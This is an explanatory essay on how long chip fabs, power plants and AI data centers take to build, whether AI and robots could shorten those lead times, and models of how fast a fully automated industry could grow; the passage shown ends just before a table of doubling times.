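# Could AI and robots shorten the time it takes to build chip fabs, power plants and data centers?

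## What has to happen before a fab, power plant or data center can run

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, and its developer can copy that file about as fast as a network can move it. But every running copy needs computer chips, which are made in factories called fabs, and the chips need electricity from power plants and a data center to house and cool them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that new facilities usually take from a year or two for a data center to four or five years for a leading-edge fab.

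These waits open a gap between what the best AI system can do and how much of that work AI does across the economy. When an AI system first matches a skilled engineer, the number of existing chips limits how many copies can work at once. Developers can run more copies by writing more efficient software or taking chips away from other uses, but beyond that they have to wait for new hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the waits at about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring a new chip technology into existing factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build new fabs.

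AI might shorten those waits, which would reduce the delay between a new capability and its wide use. Forethought expects developers to try, for example by inventing faster ways to build chip factories. Epoch AI considers whether robots could speed up work on building sites or AI could improve project designs, but calls this very speculative. Estimating how much time could be saved requires knowing how long each step takes now.

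Lead time here means the time from the decision to build a facility until it produces at its intended rate. Both points are hard to date exactly. For a fab, Epoch AI counts from when investors can credibly signal that they will pay until somewhere between the first chips, most of which may be faulty, and full output. The choice of start and end points affects the figure. Epoch AI's four to five years for a new fab includes permits and other preparation, whereas construction alone accounts for about three years at the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading AI chips.

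### Chip fabs

A fab builds transistors and other microscopic parts onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Other plants then cut up the wafers, test the pieces and package them as chips. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a typical fab as having four levels, three of which support the clean room where production happens, with 1,200 production tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. The largest fabs hold more. Semiconductor Digest reported that Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the fab builder Exyte, described one with 2,000 tools, each with an average of 50 connections to utilities and process supplies. That makes 100,000 connections. He put the labor at 30 to 40 million hours.

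TSMC's Arizona site is an example of the order of events, described in the *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) by NIST, the US agency that administers federal chip subsidies. The land was desert, zoned for ranching and farming until it was rezoned for industry in October 2020. TSMC bought it that December. The city laid water and sewer lines, and existing power lines had to be moved off the property. TSMC spent little time on design because it copied an existing fab in Tainan, Taiwan, as closely as the site and local rules allowed. Work on the first building began in April 2021. Crews put up the outer shell, fitted out the clean room inside it, and then installed the tools.

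TSMC's site needs over 600 permits, and in May 2024, three years into construction, the company had most but not all of them. Much of the permitting therefore took place during construction.

A company must order a fab's tools long before the clean room is ready. The hardest to replace is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on leading chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. After installation, engineers commission the plant, testing and adjusting it until it runs as designed. Unlike a power plant or data center, a fab then goes through a yield ramp, which lasts months, as engineers track down the causes of defects and raise the share of chips that work. NIST expected volume production from the first Arizona building in the first half of 2025, about four years after construction began.

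Some of a fab's lead time comes from commercial decisions. Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing its business needs and market demand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC reportedly moved the date for its second Arizona fab from 2028 to 2027, and an executive attributed the earlier date to demand for AI-related products.

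### Power plants

Data center developers often choose gas-fired plants, which burn natural gas in compressed air to spin a turbine that drives a generator. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says developers choose them because gas is relatively cheap and can supply power all day, and because the plants are fairly quick to build.

The developer of a gas power plant needs a site near a pipeline and high-voltage lines, and permits for the plant's emissions. It orders the turbine, the generator and the transformers, which change the voltage so that power can travel over the grid. Crews pour foundations and assemble the machinery as it arrives. Operators then commission the plant by firing the turbine, synchronizing its output with the grid and testing it at rising loads.

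A plant that sells to the grid also needs a grid connection, meaning the studies, equipment and approvals required before it may supply power. Much of the time this takes is queue time, when the developer is waiting for a grid operator, supplier or agency to start on its order or application. Shortening queue time takes different measures than shortening working time. For example, a crew that works twice as fast can assemble a turbine sooner, but that doesn't move the order up the manufacturer's queue.

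### Data centers

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers. It differs from an ordinary data center mainly in how much power it draws in a small space. One widely used Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and consumes more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary rack. Air can't carry off that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates mounted on the chips. One gigawatt, the output of a large power plant, supplies fewer than ten thousand of these racks.

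The electrical equipment between the grid and the racks is a large part of the project. *How to Build an AI Data Center* (2024), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, lists large transformers, switchgear (the equipment that switches and protects circuits) and in some cases a new substation. Some developers build a gas plant on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was to start with on-site gas power and connect to the grid as it grew.

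Analysts can follow the sequence of construction at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, a timeline updated in September 2026, land clearing began in December 2024 and foundations were under way by October 2025. By April 2026 two buildings had finished roofs and most of their cooling equipment, and work on the roofs and cooling of two others continued. Epoch AI expected new power stations to serve the site from December 2026 and the first phase to open at the start of 2028, well over a year after the first roofs were finished.

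Builders increasingly treat power and computing as a single project. *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026) summarizes a talk by Catherine Hunt Ryan, who runs the construction company Bechtel's manufacturing and technology business. She said that grid connections now take several years, so the power supply has to be planned and delivered in step with the data center. She estimated that building one gigawatt of computing takes more than 5,000 craft workers at its peak.

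### Where AI could save time

AI could take over cognitive work such as drawing up designs, checking them for clashes, planning the schedule, preparing permit applications and reading the replies. This needs no new machines on the site. Exyte already promotes a version of this idea called virtual commissioning, in which engineers test a detailed computer model of the fab before it is built, so that they find obstacles while changes are still cheap. AI that can do the engineers' part of this work could do more testing, and do it earlier.

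AI could also direct human workers. People would still do the lifting, welding and fitting, while an AI system told them what to do next, checked their work through a camera and answered questions. How much time this could save depends on how much of the delay comes from missing know-how. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install its equipment. Blaschitz pointed to experience as a reason Taiwan builds fabs faster than the West, saying that Taiwanese crews work from drawings that leave out half the detail a Western crew would need.

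Robots that replace physical labor would shorten construction the most, since they could provide extra workers as well as knowledge and could work through the night. They also depend on the most new hardware, because someone has to build the robots first. Forethought similarly separates researching and designing better chips, which AI could do on a computer, from building and running chip factories, which includes mining, transport and assembly. It expects AI to automate this physical work last.

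### The critical path

Speeding up a step can shorten a project only if the step is on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. *Best Practice 6*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates this with the finishing of a house. Laying the floors takes six days. Then one crew fits the kitchen cabinets in two days while another fits the laundry room cabinets in one. Setting the plumbing fixtures takes three more days and can't start until both sets of cabinets are in. The job therefore takes 6 + 2 + 3 = 11 days. Fitting the laundry room cabinets faster wouldn't shorten it, because that step already has a day to spare, but each day of delay in fitting the kitchen cabinets would add a day to the job.

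If AI speeds up some of the steps, the time along the path becomes:

new duration = sum over critical steps of (old duration / speedup)

Suppose a fab needs 60 months: 12 for permits, 24 for construction, 12 for tool installation and 12 for the yield ramp. These are round numbers for illustration, and the example assumes that the steps don't overlap.

| Step (months) | Before | Construction four times faster | Instant construction | Every step twice as fast |
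|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Construction | 24 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Tool installation | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Yield ramp | 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 36 | 30 |

If robots built four times as fast, the 60-month total would fall by 30 percent. Even if they built instantly, the project would still take three years, because the other steps take 36 months. Doubling the speed of every step would save more time than either, cutting the total to 30 months. In general, if a share f of the critical path doesn't get faster, the whole project can speed up by at most a factor of 1/f, which is about 1.7 here because f is 0.6.

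The formula holds only while the same steps remain critical. GAO warns that the critical path "is not constant" because steps with time to spare can become critical once others finish early. In the house, cutting the kitchen work from two days to half a day saves one day instead of one and a half, because the plumber now has to wait for the laundry room. The same can happen to the fab. Suppose the company orders its tools on the first day and the supplier needs 30 months to deliver them. At the old pace, the building is ready in month 36, so the tools arrive six months early. With construction four times faster, the building is ready in month 18 and stands empty for a year. The project then takes 30 + 12 + 12 = 54 months instead of the 42 in the table, and two thirds of the saving is lost. A planner therefore has to add up every chain of steps again and take the longest.

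### Duration and the number of projects

How fast total capacity grows depends on both how long each project takes and how many projects are under way at once. Suppose an industry starts ten fabs a year and each takes five years. Fifty are under way at any time, and ten open each year. If the industry begins starting twenty a year, ten will still open each year for the next five years. After that, twenty will open each year, even though each fab still takes five years.

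If the industry keeps starting ten fabs a year but cuts the building time from five years to two and a half, each new fab opens two and a half years sooner. For a while, more than ten open each year, because the faster projects finish alongside slower ones that started earlier. Openings then return to ten a year. Faster building permanently raises that number only if it frees something that was limiting new starts. For example, if the industry has only enough crews to work on fifty projects at once, crews that finish in half the time can take on twice as many projects each year. But if the supply of tools is the limit, the freed crews have nothing to install.

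Real builders also overlap their projects. TSMC began its second Arizona building in February 2022, ten months after starting the first and years before the first was due to reach volume production. The industry association SEMI expected work to start on 18 new fabs worldwide in 2025. Developers also build large data centers in phases, with several buildings under construction at once. But Epoch AI notes that a developer may want to learn from the first buildings before committing to the later ones, in which case the later ones have to wait.

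How long a project takes matters more when finished projects supply what the next ones need. This would be true in an industrial explosion, the rapidly compounding growth that some researchers expect once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Each new generation of factories would have to wait for the previous one to start producing, no matter how many projects ran in parallel.

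## How long these facilities take to build, and the fastest on record

Most published build times start at groundbreaking, which leaves out planning. In *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024) measured both stages for about 260,000 US apartment buildings, offices, hotels, shops and warehouses. Weighted by value, the projects that went ahead spent about a year and a half in planning and another year and a half in construction, so counting from groundbreaking misses about half the lead time. It also misses nearly all of the 37 percent of projects that developers abandoned, because they dropped them before construction started. The sample didn't include data centers, fabs or power plants, which may differ.

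### Data centers

Epoch AI estimates build times for the largest AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts from the first visible land clearing or construction until the site can draw one gigawatt, including power for cooling, though the rest of the campus may still be under construction then. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for the sites it covered. The low end was a projection by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for Colossus 2, its second data center in Memphis, Tennessee.

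Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would reach one gigawatt. The table below compares those forecasts with its later data. The later data cover only the power available to computing equipment. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times as high, so the table counts a site as reaching one gigawatt once its computing equipment has roughly 770 megawatts.

| Site | First land clearing | First buildings running | One gigawatt, as forecast in November 2025 | One gigawatt, on later data | Months from clearing to one gigawatt |
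|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI and Oracle) | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 29 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | September 2025 | May 2026 | April 2027 (projected) | 60 |
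| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | April 2023 | October 2025 | March 2026 | None projected | – |

None of the five met its forecast. Fayetteville was smaller than expected. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now lists the site's full size as 636 megawatts of computing power, or about 830 megawatts in total. The other four were late. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has the site passing one gigawatt after about 16 months instead of the 12 xAI had projected.

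Some of the slips are too small to mean much, because Epoch AI often has to infer when a building starts operating. Without direct evidence, it assumes this happens 150 days after the roof is finished. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the date for the buildings that took the site past one gigawatt from how long earlier buildings took, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* does the same for the last two of that site's eight buildings.

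The delay at Prometheus is much longer, and its cause is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, Meta houses many of the computers in weatherproof tents, and it began clearing land for the northern group of tents in June 2025. By the end of August 2026, twelve tents there looked finished but had no power, because the gas plants that would supply them weren't running. Epoch AI expects six of the tents to wait for power until mid-2028. Putting up the tents faster wouldn't have brought their computers online sooner. The site's five-year total also includes the three years before Meta started on these tents.

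The choice of starting point can more than halve a reported build time. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that the first seven buildings at New Carlisle were running within seven months of construction starting in September 2024. Epoch AI's satellite images show land clearing in February 2024, and Epoch counts the seven buildings as running from June 2025, 16 months later.

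Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to a report by the research firm Sightline Climate cited in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Developers planned to finish 140 projects in 2026, with a total power demand of 16 gigawatts. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be delayed, according to Hiar (2026) in *Data center construction delays grow*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported a similar finding from SynMax, which analyzes satellite images.

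SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers, disputed such claims. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had moved by only about 1 percent for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for shared sites run by other operators. Both sides could be right, because Sightline and SynMax compared progress with the developers' planned dates, which SemiAnalysis may never have believed. A missed date can mean the plan was too optimistic, so it doesn't by itself show that construction has slowed.

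### Chip fabs

US fabs built between 2010 and 2020 took an average of about 30 months to construct, according to Epoch AI. Asian builders are faster. Blaschitz, the Exyte executive, has said construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States.

TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020, eleven months before construction began. In 2023 it warned of a delay to 2025, but the site reached volume production in the last quarter of 2024. That was about three and a half years after construction began and four and a half after the announcement, in line with Epoch AI's general estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. TSMC copied an existing fab, and a company that couldn't do that might need longer.

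Starting with an existing building saves less time for fabs than for data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a working fab takes about two years, because the new equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

### Power plants

Large US power plants (100 to 1,000 megawatts) have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI. It assumed two to three years for new plants serving AI, reasoning that strong demand might remove some of the usual delays.

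Nuclear plants take much longer, at least in the United States. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia each took a little over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. Chinese builders usually take five to seven years.

Crews typically finish a large solar farm in one to two years, but running a data center on solar power alone would take a very large one. Patel and Dean (2025) estimate in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that a one-gigawatt data center would need four to seven gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for the nights. They estimate that installing panels that turn to follow the sun would take 20,000 acres and 30,000 workers. Panels fixed in place might need only about 6,000 acres and a few thousand workers. Crews can work on many parts of a solar farm at once, so the build time depends heavily on how many workers the developer can find.

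Developers can get power fastest by bringing in mobile gas turbines. In the summer of 2025, xAI installed 18 of them at a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. By mid-May 2026, less than a year later, Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* counted about 59 turbines there in satellite images, with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large power plant.

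It could do this partly because the site already had high-voltage lines and because Mississippi regulators exempt trailer-mounted turbines from air permits for up to a year. Civil rights and environmental groups have sued over the turbines, and xAI has told the court that its data centers can't currently operate without them.

### Do larger projects slow growth?

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how lead times change as an AI company spends more on computing:

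| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting AI chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying AI chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

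Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year to the lead time, and it expected this to slow growth. It assumed that investors expand in steps and wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next, so the delays from longer builds add up. For example, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity, multiplying by about 2.2 each year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would push the date to about 2035.

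Epoch AI expected long lead times to cause a slowdown even with automation and a possible government crash program. This was a judgment, and Epoch AI didn't calculate how much time automation could save. It also acknowledged that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months.

The two data centers xAI has built in Memphis fit the rule of one year per tenfold increase in computing capacity well. The first Colossus reached the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in a little over four months. Colossus 2 reached eleven times that capacity, the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, in just under 16 months, about eleven months longer than the first.

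That is only one pair of projects, though, and Meta's Hyperion is ahead of earlier expectations. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the site to reach its planned size of more than 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects 1.6 gigawatts of computing power in early 2028, a little over three years after land clearing began.

Longer lead times haven't yet produced a clear slowdown at the largest sites. Two 2026 analyses listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that since mid-2024 the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven months. The 2025 forecast was about a company's total computing capacity, so these records are only an indirect test of it.

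The largest data centers may also soon grow more slowly. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* projected that no site would overtake Colossus 2 until October 2027. If Hyperion then opens on schedule with the equivalent of 4.1 million H100s, the record for computing power at one site will have doubled about every ten months since June 2026, compared with every seven months before.

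Growth has continued partly because developers have overlapped their projects, whereas the forecast assumed they would wait for results from one before starting the next. Crews began clearing land for Colossus 2 less than six months after the first Colossus reached 100,000 chips. Meta started on Hyperion in December 2024, before any part of Prometheus was running. The forecast will be tested hardest when AI companies need many new fabs, which have the longest lead times in the table.

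### xAI's first Colossus

xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built the first Colossus in 122 days, after hearing that it would take 24 months, and then doubled the number of chips to 200,000 in another 92 days. The dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* roughly support the 122-day figure. Work on the site began on April 24, 2024, and the data center reached 100,000 H100s 131 days later, on September 2.

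xAI didn't have to put up a building, because it moved into an empty factory where Electrolux had made appliances. According to the newsletter article *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a holding company bought the 785,000-square-foot plant for $35 million in December 2023. The article treats the purchase as the start of xAI's project, but the city's chamber of commerce first pitched Memphis to Musk on March 10, 2024, as Daily Memphian's *Behind the Musk deal* (2024) recounts.

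The site also had most of the utilities it needed. *xAi Project Quick Facts*, from the city's utility company, MLGW, lists an existing gas main and a water main with spare capacity. But the site did not have enough electricity. R&D World reported that only 15 megawatts were available at first, while Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips and their supporting equipment needed 139 megawatts.

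xAI therefore brought its own power. Mobile generators began arriving in June 2024, and the company used Tesla batteries to smooth out swings in demand. According to R&D World, it also leased a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States.

Meanwhile, xAI was working to get a large grid connection. The board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies the city's utility, approved the power agreement in November 2024, two months after the data center reached 100,000 chips. In January 2025 the utility was still working on xAI's first request for 150 megawatts, according to Fortune's *xAI could have power problems in Memphis* (2025). The connection came into use around May 1, according to Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025). By then the data center had been running for eight months, mostly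 on temporary power. This let xAI start before the grid connection was ready, but it didn't make the connection itself much faster.

Local officials helped. In the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity meets potency*, the mayor thanked the utility and credited local people with devising new processes to keep up. Louisville Public Media's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) quotes the TVA's chief executive as saying that the TVA was obliged to serve the site but could set conditions, including that xAI use less power when demand peaks.

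xAI got its turbines running more easily than it got a grid connection. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported that the company ran more than 30 turbines without permits. County officials maintained that xAI didn't need permits, despite a longstanding federal policy requiring them, and then issued one for 15 turbines in July 2025.

xAI hasn't published what it paid for speed, but the cost of waiting suggests why it was willing to pay a lot. Epoch AI puts the cost of the data center at $5.3 billion when it reached 100,000 chips. Patel and Dean estimate that chips make up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's cost and lose their value within about three years. On those figures, each month that the chips sat idle would have wasted about $100 million. For comparison, *The Factory That Changed Everything* puts the cost of the substation that xAI paid for at $24 million. Patel and Dean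 make the same point about power plants. Power generation accounts for only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so a developer might gladly pay twice as much to get it sooner.

The 122 days cover only part of the project. It took 176 days to go from the chamber's pitch to 100,000 chips, and just over a year to go from the start of work to the large grid connection. xAI's own timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, two months more than the 122 and 92 days added together. None of these counts include the time suppliers spent making the chips, generators and cooling equipment. Installation was quick once the equipment arrived. Nvidia says training began 19 days after the first rack was delivered.

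xAI repeated much of this approach at Colossus 2, again starting with an existing warehouse and mobile turbines. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* relayed an estimate by SemiAnalysis that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 for similar projects by other companies. Epoch AI's dates are closer to eight months. Bisnow also reported that a full gigawatt was possible three months after the first 200 megawatts, but that step took about eight.

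### Tesla's Shanghai factory

Tesla also built its first car factory in China exceptionally fast, and in this case the company started with bare land. Tesla counted 168 working days, or nearly eight calendar months, from receiving its permits to finishing the plant. It broke ground in January 2019 and delivered the first cars to employees at the end of December.

The preparation had started well before that. Tesla signed an agreement with the Shanghai government in July 2018 and secured the land that October. The city strongly supported the project, and Chinese banks lent money for it. Tesla also knew how to make the car, the Model 3, because it was already building it in California. At first most of the parts came from abroad, so the factory could open before Tesla had a full network of local suppliers.

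A fab would be harder to build this way. A car factory can start selling cars while its production lines are still speeding up, whereas a new fab may have to discard many of its first chips. A fab also needs much scarcer equipment.

### Typical builds and records

The fastest builds show that much of the usual time isn't physically necessary. xAI filled a data center with 100,000 chips in about four months, when builders were quoting 18 to 24 months for new construction. It used ordinary human crews and equipment already on the market. It saved much of the time by choosing a site that already had a building and utilities, paying for temporary equipment and starting before the permanent power supply was ready. AI systems could help other developers find such sites and plan more of the work in parallel, but they couldn't provide every developer with an empty factory next to a gas main.

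The record-setting projects are also a sample selected for speed. Epoch AI's *Data centers* covers 99 sites, and even if all their builders were equally skilled, the fastest would beat the average because some projects have better sites and fewer mishaps. Estimating how much time xAI's methods save would require results from every developer who tried them, including those whose projects ran late.

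Some of these methods also become harder to use as more developers adopt them. Patel and Dean write that data center companies spent two decades reusing power infrastructure from closed factories, but now build from scratch and compete for the same equipment and skilled workers. If one project needs a quarter of the country's mobile cooling capacity, at most four such projects can run at once until manufacturers make more cooling equipment.

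## Models of how fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Shorter build times would matter most if each finished factory helped to build the next ones. Several researchers have estimated how fast production could grow in that case, assuming that AI and robots do all the work but that factories and machines are otherwise much like today's. They estimate that production would double roughly once a year, whereas physical output now takes decades to double.

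### Estimates from simple ratios

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note they describe as rough, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar define an industrial explosion as a rapid increase in physical capabilities, driven by robot factories that build more and better robot factories. A network of factories would make the parts for one another's machines and for the robots that run them, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

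Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. First, AI systems would direct human workers. The researchers estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run companies and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. Robots would then take over the physical work and make more robots, so that growth compounds. Finally, very small machines might do the building and double their numbers in days or weeks. That range is based on fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose populations can double in about six weeks. Complex things can therefore reproduce that quickly, but nobody yet knows how to build machines that do.

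They estimate the robot factories' initial doubling time in two ways. One compares the value of the buildings and machines in US factories with the value the factories add in a year. A factory with $1 billion of buildings and machines that adds $1 billion of value a year could, in principle, take one year to produce as much capital as it contains. If it added $500 million a year, it would take two years.

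Their figures for US manufacturing in 2022 are $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added, but both must be in trillions. Manufacturing makes up around 9.5 percent of US GDP, according to Potter (2025), which comes to more than $2 trillion. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real private fixed investment* series shows that companies were already spending $42 billion to $70 billion a year on factory buildings alone between 2007 and early 2009. The error doesn't change the result, which depends only on the ratio of capital to value added. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives about two years.

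The two-year figure is the time the factories would take to produce as much capital as they already have. If new capital began producing as soon as it was built, compounding would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years. Accounting for machines that wear out would lengthen it.

Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and building them faster might cost more. Davidson and Hadshar consider this a small correction, because very ambitious projects have finished in less than a year. They also leave out the cost of labor, but expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh it. Finally, they think AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which lowers their estimate from around two years to about a year or less.

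The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night could do three times as much work, and expert AI direction might double that, so its work would be worth about $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

A doubling time of five months is unrealistic because of factory construction. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, factory space would have to double every year too, and each robot's price would have to cover about ten times as much of the factory's cost. To double in five months, builders would also have to finish in weeks a factory that now takes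 one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar think that both problems largely disappear at a doubling time of two years, so they raise their estimate to between one and two years. They then subtract the cost of human engineers and managers, which lowers the estimate to about a year or less.

They put less weight on this method than on comparing capital with value added. This method also values the robot's work at human wages, which would probably fall once robots were plentiful.

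They expect growth to speed up from there as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Judging from how costs have fallen in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled.

### The input-output model

A factory that builds another factory depends on other industries. It needs steel, the steel mill needs ore and electricity, and the power plant needs machinery and more steel. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, traces these links across 398 industries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of articles. He assumes that AGI exists, by which he loosely means AI that can substitute for human labor across the economy.

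He starts with the 2017 US input-output table, which shows what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. He then adds data on the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how fast they wear out.

Suppose a single industry makes everything, including its own machines. For each dollar of yearly output, it uses up 40 cents' worth of materials, loses 10 cents' worth of equipment to wear and needs $1 of equipment in place. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, so equipment and output can both grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.5 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 1.4 years.

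With many industries, the same bookkeeping has to balance for every product at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists each industry's annual output. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials, Dx is the part that replaces worn-out capital, and gBx is the part that adds new capital, where g is the growth rate. The model assumes that people consume nothing. Binder solves for the one mix of industries that lets them all keep growing at the same rate. That rate is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces.

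In the resulting economy, construction makes up 19.5 percent of output, up from 4.7 percent today, and machinery makes up 17.1 percent, up from 1.1 percent. The shares of services and consumer goods fall. The transition would take several years, and Binder models it separately.

The growth rate also depends on how many hours the factories run. If labor cost nothing and companies used their plants as they do now, the rate would be 0.61 a year. Binder mostly uses what American manufacturers told the Census Bureau they could produce in an emergency, running around the clock but still stopping for maintenance. That raises the rate to 0.85. Running every machine every hour of the week would give 1.38, but equipment has to cool down and cutting tools need replacing.

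Results for other rich countries are similar. Using a coarser table of 45 industries and assuming factories run as they do now, Binder gets 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. He sets aside higher figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data.

### What the robots and computers cost

Labor would still cost something, because the economy would have to make robots and AI chips. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works almost without a break. For the computing, he uses an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that a quadrillion calculations per second could match a human brain. By that estimate, a server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of about 130 workers. The server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center.

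These costs lower the growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79, which gives a doubling time of a little under eleven months. But Carlsmith's range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises to a year and a half. Binder (2026) wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a tenfold increase wouldn't affect growth significantly, but by his earlier figures the growth rate would drop by about two fifths.

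The estimate of computing costs could also be off by more than a factor of ten. Replying to readers under the forum name djbinder, he accepted that growth could be much slower if AI workers needed a thousand times as much computing. He expected the slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

### Raw materials and energy

Fast growth would use up the best deposits, after which miners would need more equipment for every ton. The copper content of mined ore, for example, has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent today, so miners have to process four times as much rock for the same amount of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, and doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take about that much again. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per ton, and 3.3 times as much in an economy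 ten times the present size.

Even so, metals barely slow growth in the model. The fast-growing economy consists largely of steel, and iron ore is plentiful enough that a tenfold larger economy would need only 1.4 times as much mining capital per ton of iron. Aluminum can replace copper in most wiring. Binder finds that scarcer ores would lower the growth rate by about 0.02. Some minor metals, including the dysprosium in high-temperature magnets, would become much more expensive, but he expects producers to pay the higher price or use substitutes.

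Oil is a more serious limit. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and Binder calculates that building four times the present stock of capital would use up most of the rest. Natural gas would last longer and coal longer still, but burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. An automated economy would therefore probably have to run on electricity from other sources. At the costs projected for 2030, a grid powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage would reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. Nuclear power would reduce it to 0.50.

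Even 0.45 may be too high for solar power. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive.

Binder's headline result uses a milder assumption, that mining and drilling need twice as much capital. This lowers growth to 0.70. He means the assumption to cover both poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels, but 0.70 is well above his growth figures for a grid with storage or nuclear power. His headline doubling time is therefore too short for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. In his later essay, he says electrification at today's costs would put the doubling time closer to two years than one.

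### What a construction lag does to growth

All the growth rates so far hold only if new factories start producing immediately. In reality there is a construction lag, the time between committing resources to a piece of capital and having it produce. A simplified economy with only one kind of capital shows how much this lag matters.

Suppose that capital K produces a times its own value each year and that its owners reinvest everything. Without a lag, capital grows at the rate a. With a lag of L years, the capital that starts work today comes from the output of L years ago:

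dK/dt = a·K(t − L)

If the economy grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller L years ago by a factor of e^(−gL). Substituting this gives

g = a·e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides because the faster the economy grows, the smaller it was when work on today's new factories began. The equation has no simple solution, but a computer can solve it by trial and error. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, next to those from Binder's full model with a lag on structures but not equipment.

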